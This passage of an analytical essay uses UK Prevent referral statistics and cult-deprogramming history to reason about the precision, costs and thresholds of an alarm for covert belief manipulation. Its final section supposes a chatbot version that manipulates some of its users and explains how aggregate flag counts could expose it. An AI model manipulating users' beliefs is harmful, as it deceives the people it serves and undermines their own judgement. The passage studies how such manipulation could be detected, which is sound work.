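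The 18% depends heavily on what officials count. The Home Office's *Individuals referred to and supported through the Prevent Programme* (2025) shows the share of referrals adopted rising from 7% in the year to March 2024 to 17% the following year. Most of the rise came from officials counting a case when the panel makes its decision, instead of when the person agrees to take part. In the latest figures, 56% of people in adopted cases agreed to support, or roughly 10% of all referrals. The Home Office's *Letter from Home Secretary to Timothy Jacques* (2026) gives totals since 2015 of more than 66,000 referrals and over 5,700 people who accepted support, or about 9%.

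The share of referrals that panels adopt can also overstate how often a referral was right. Panels adopt some cases only to find out whether the person is susceptible to radicalisation. FE Week's *Statutory Prevent duty led to over-reporting of referrals in colleges, review finds* reports that an independent commission found some adopted cases involve no real risk of radicalisation. But the share can also understate how often referrals were right, because the referrals that police close without further action include people already receiving support and people too dangerous for Prevent to manage.

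No later event shows which referrals were correct. Of the 1,123 adopted cases that had closed by September 2025, 85% ended with no remaining concern about radicalisation. Successful support would produce that result, but so would adopting many people who had never been at risk. The National Audit Office's *Reducing Radicalisation* (2026) found evidence that the programme helps those who receive support, but it called the effect on terrorism inherently difficult to prove. Investigators who stopped a covert campaign early would also struggle to show that it would have shifted opinion.

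The adoption rates for different kinds of referral are more informative than the overall figure. In the year to March 2025, panels adopted 34% of referrals about extreme right-wing views and 26% of those about Islamist extremism, but only 4% of those in which police could identify no ideology. Referrals that point to something specific are evidently much more likely to be adopted than those based on a general worry about someone. Similarly, an alarm about belief shifts should be more precise if it responds only when a shift comes with a specific sign, such as a cluster of accounts using the same unusual phrase.

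The people who raise the alarm also have reasons to raise it too often. A witness told a House of Commons committee that teachers are frightened of missing a case because the consequences could be serious. After a teenager murdered three girls in Southport in July 2024, it emerged that Prevent had received referrals about him years before. The Home Office links a continuing rise in referrals about fascination with extreme violence to greater awareness since the attack. The Children's Commissioner for England found that 79% of 4,715 referrals of children in the year to March 2025 were closed without progressing through the programme.

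The share of referrals that panels adopt has not fallen as referrals have increased. Referrals were 17% higher and adoptions 23% higher in the latest 12 months than in the year to March 2025, although the two periods overlap by six months. The extra referrals may have been as well founded as the earlier ones, or panels may have become more willing to adopt doubtful cases. The National Audit Office says that panels are discussing more borderline cases and warns that different areas may decide them inconsistently.

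An automated alarm would probably be less precise than Prevent. A teacher who makes a referral usually knows the pupil and has a particular reason to worry, so the people referred have already been screened. Software that checked every chatbot user would have no such screening, and manipulation would be much rarer among the people it checked.

### What false alarms and misses cost

A false accusation of manipulation harms people whose opinions are their own. Richards observes that dissent becomes easier to dismiss once someone links it to foreign influence. For example, when residents object to a project for ordinary reasons, others can come to distrust a true fact about the residents' electricity bills because a covert account repeated it.

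Responding to an alarm can itself harm individuals. Parents in the cult dispute paid deprogrammers as much as tens of thousands of dollars to kidnap their adult children and lock them up. Barker reports that many of the converts returned to their movement more fanatical than before and no longer trusted their parents. Most would probably have left if their families had waited. In 1987, a court convicted a committee member of a British anti-cult group of kidnapping and injuring a 32-year-old Scientologist.

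Even a milder response has drawbacks. The Home Office stresses that a Prevent referral does not lead to a criminal record. But Rights & Security International, a campaign group, says police automatically share the data with many other government bodies, and the person referred usually does not know. The records can include inaccurate information about someone's religion, opinions or mental health. The equivalent for a chatbot company would be a file of users whose beliefs seemed to change too quickly.

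Some wrong alarms still help people. In the year to March 2025, police sent 62% of the referrals they judged unsuitable for Channel to other services, mainly in education, health and local government. About a third of all referrals were for people with a recorded mental health condition or a form of neurodiversity such as autism. An alarm could likewise help a user who develops a delusion while talking to an honest chatbot.

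Missing a real case can do far more harm than any single false alarm. For example, if a covert campaign changed the result of a close election, an investigation a year later could not undo the harm. But many weak alarms can also make it more likely that a real case is mishandled, because the people who assess them have less time for each. In *Lessons for Prevent*, Anderson (2025) reviewed the cases of the Southport killer and of the man who murdered the MP David Amess in 2021. Prevent had received referrals about both, so the failures came after the alarm was raised.

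### When to investigate and when to accuse

Whether to act on an alarm depends on the probability that it is right and on what each kind of mistake would cost. Let p be the probability that manipulation caused the shift, B the benefit of acting if it did, and C the cost of acting if it did not. Acting is worthwhile when pB is greater than (1 − p)C, which means when

p > C / (B + C)

A quiet investigation that finds nothing does little harm, though it takes some staff time and intrudes on the privacy of the account holders whose records investigators read. Suppose the benefit of finding a real campaign early is 20 times as large as that harm. Investigating alarms is then worthwhile if their precision is above 1/21, or about 5%. The alarm in the first example has a precision of 17%, well above that threshold. The monitor would carry out about six investigations for each real campaign it found,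 which is a reasonable workload for a platform or an election authority.

A public accusation needs a much higher probability, because a false one is hard to take back and discredits people who sincerely hold the opinion. Investigators can also often get most of the practical benefit without accusing anyone, by removing the accounts or warning the company that hosts them. If a wrong accusation does nine times as much harm as a correct one does good, the threshold is 90%. The 80% that independent evidence would give is too low, since one accusation in five would be wrong, and the more realistic figure of 29% is far lower.

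These examples use invented figures for the harm done by false and missed alarms, and the real harm varies with the circumstances. A public warning is more useful in the last week before an election, while voters can still take it into account. But a false warning also does more damage then, because there is less time to correct it. Anyone proposing a lower threshold before an election has to show that the added benefit is larger than the added harm.

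Investigators can also publish only the claims that pass the test. A platform's records may make it nearly certain that one organisation runs a group of fake accounts, even if it remains unlikely that those accounts turned the public against a policy. Announcing only the first finding, along with how many people had seen the posts, would expose the campaign without telling millions of people that someone else had chosen their opinions.

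Alarms about individuals call for a different response. At a precision of 1.6%, a company would have to examine about 63 people's conversations to find one person manipulated by an AI. That is below the 5% threshold for investigation, and examining conversations also intrudes on privacy more than examining public posts does.

The company could investigate the chatbot instead of its users. Suppose that 10,000 people use one version of a chatbot and that the alarm normally flags 5% of them, or 500. If the errors for different users are independent, chance will rarely change that number by more than about 45. Suppose also that this version manipulates 200 of its users. The alarm would catch 160 of them and wrongly flag 490 of the other 9,800 users, or 650 people in total. No single flag would be reliable, but the excess of 150 would be far too large to be due to chance. The company could then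 read the instructions given to that version and test how it behaves, without investigating any individual user. A major news event could also raise the total, so the company would first need to check whether the beliefs of people using its other versions had shifted in the same direction over the same days.
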